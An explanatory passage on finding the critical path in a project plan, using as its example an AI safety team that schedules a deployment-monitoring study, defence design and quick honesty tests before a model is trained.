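A team can look for serial work in its plans by asking which results each task has to wait for. The longest chain of dependent tasks determines the earliest possible finish. Suppose developers will train a new model in ten weeks. Before then, the safety team wants to watch agents in long deployments for six weeks, spend two weeks designing a defence against any problems that appear, and test it for one week. These steps take nine weeks in sequence, so the team can delay starting by at most a week. The team also wants to test fifty honesty methods for half an hour each. With enough chips, it could run these tests in parallel and leave them all until the last day.

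Starting with the work that seems easiest may therefore be a mistake. The fifty quick tests would give the team something to report on the first afternoon, but if they delayed the deployment study by two weeks, the defence wouldn't be ready in time. The team should start the study first and run the quick tests while waiting for its results.

Faster hardware or a better coding agent also helps most on the longest chain. If an agent cut the design of the defence from two weeks to two days, the project would finish twelve days sooner, but making the fifty honesty tests instantaneous wouldn't change the finish date.
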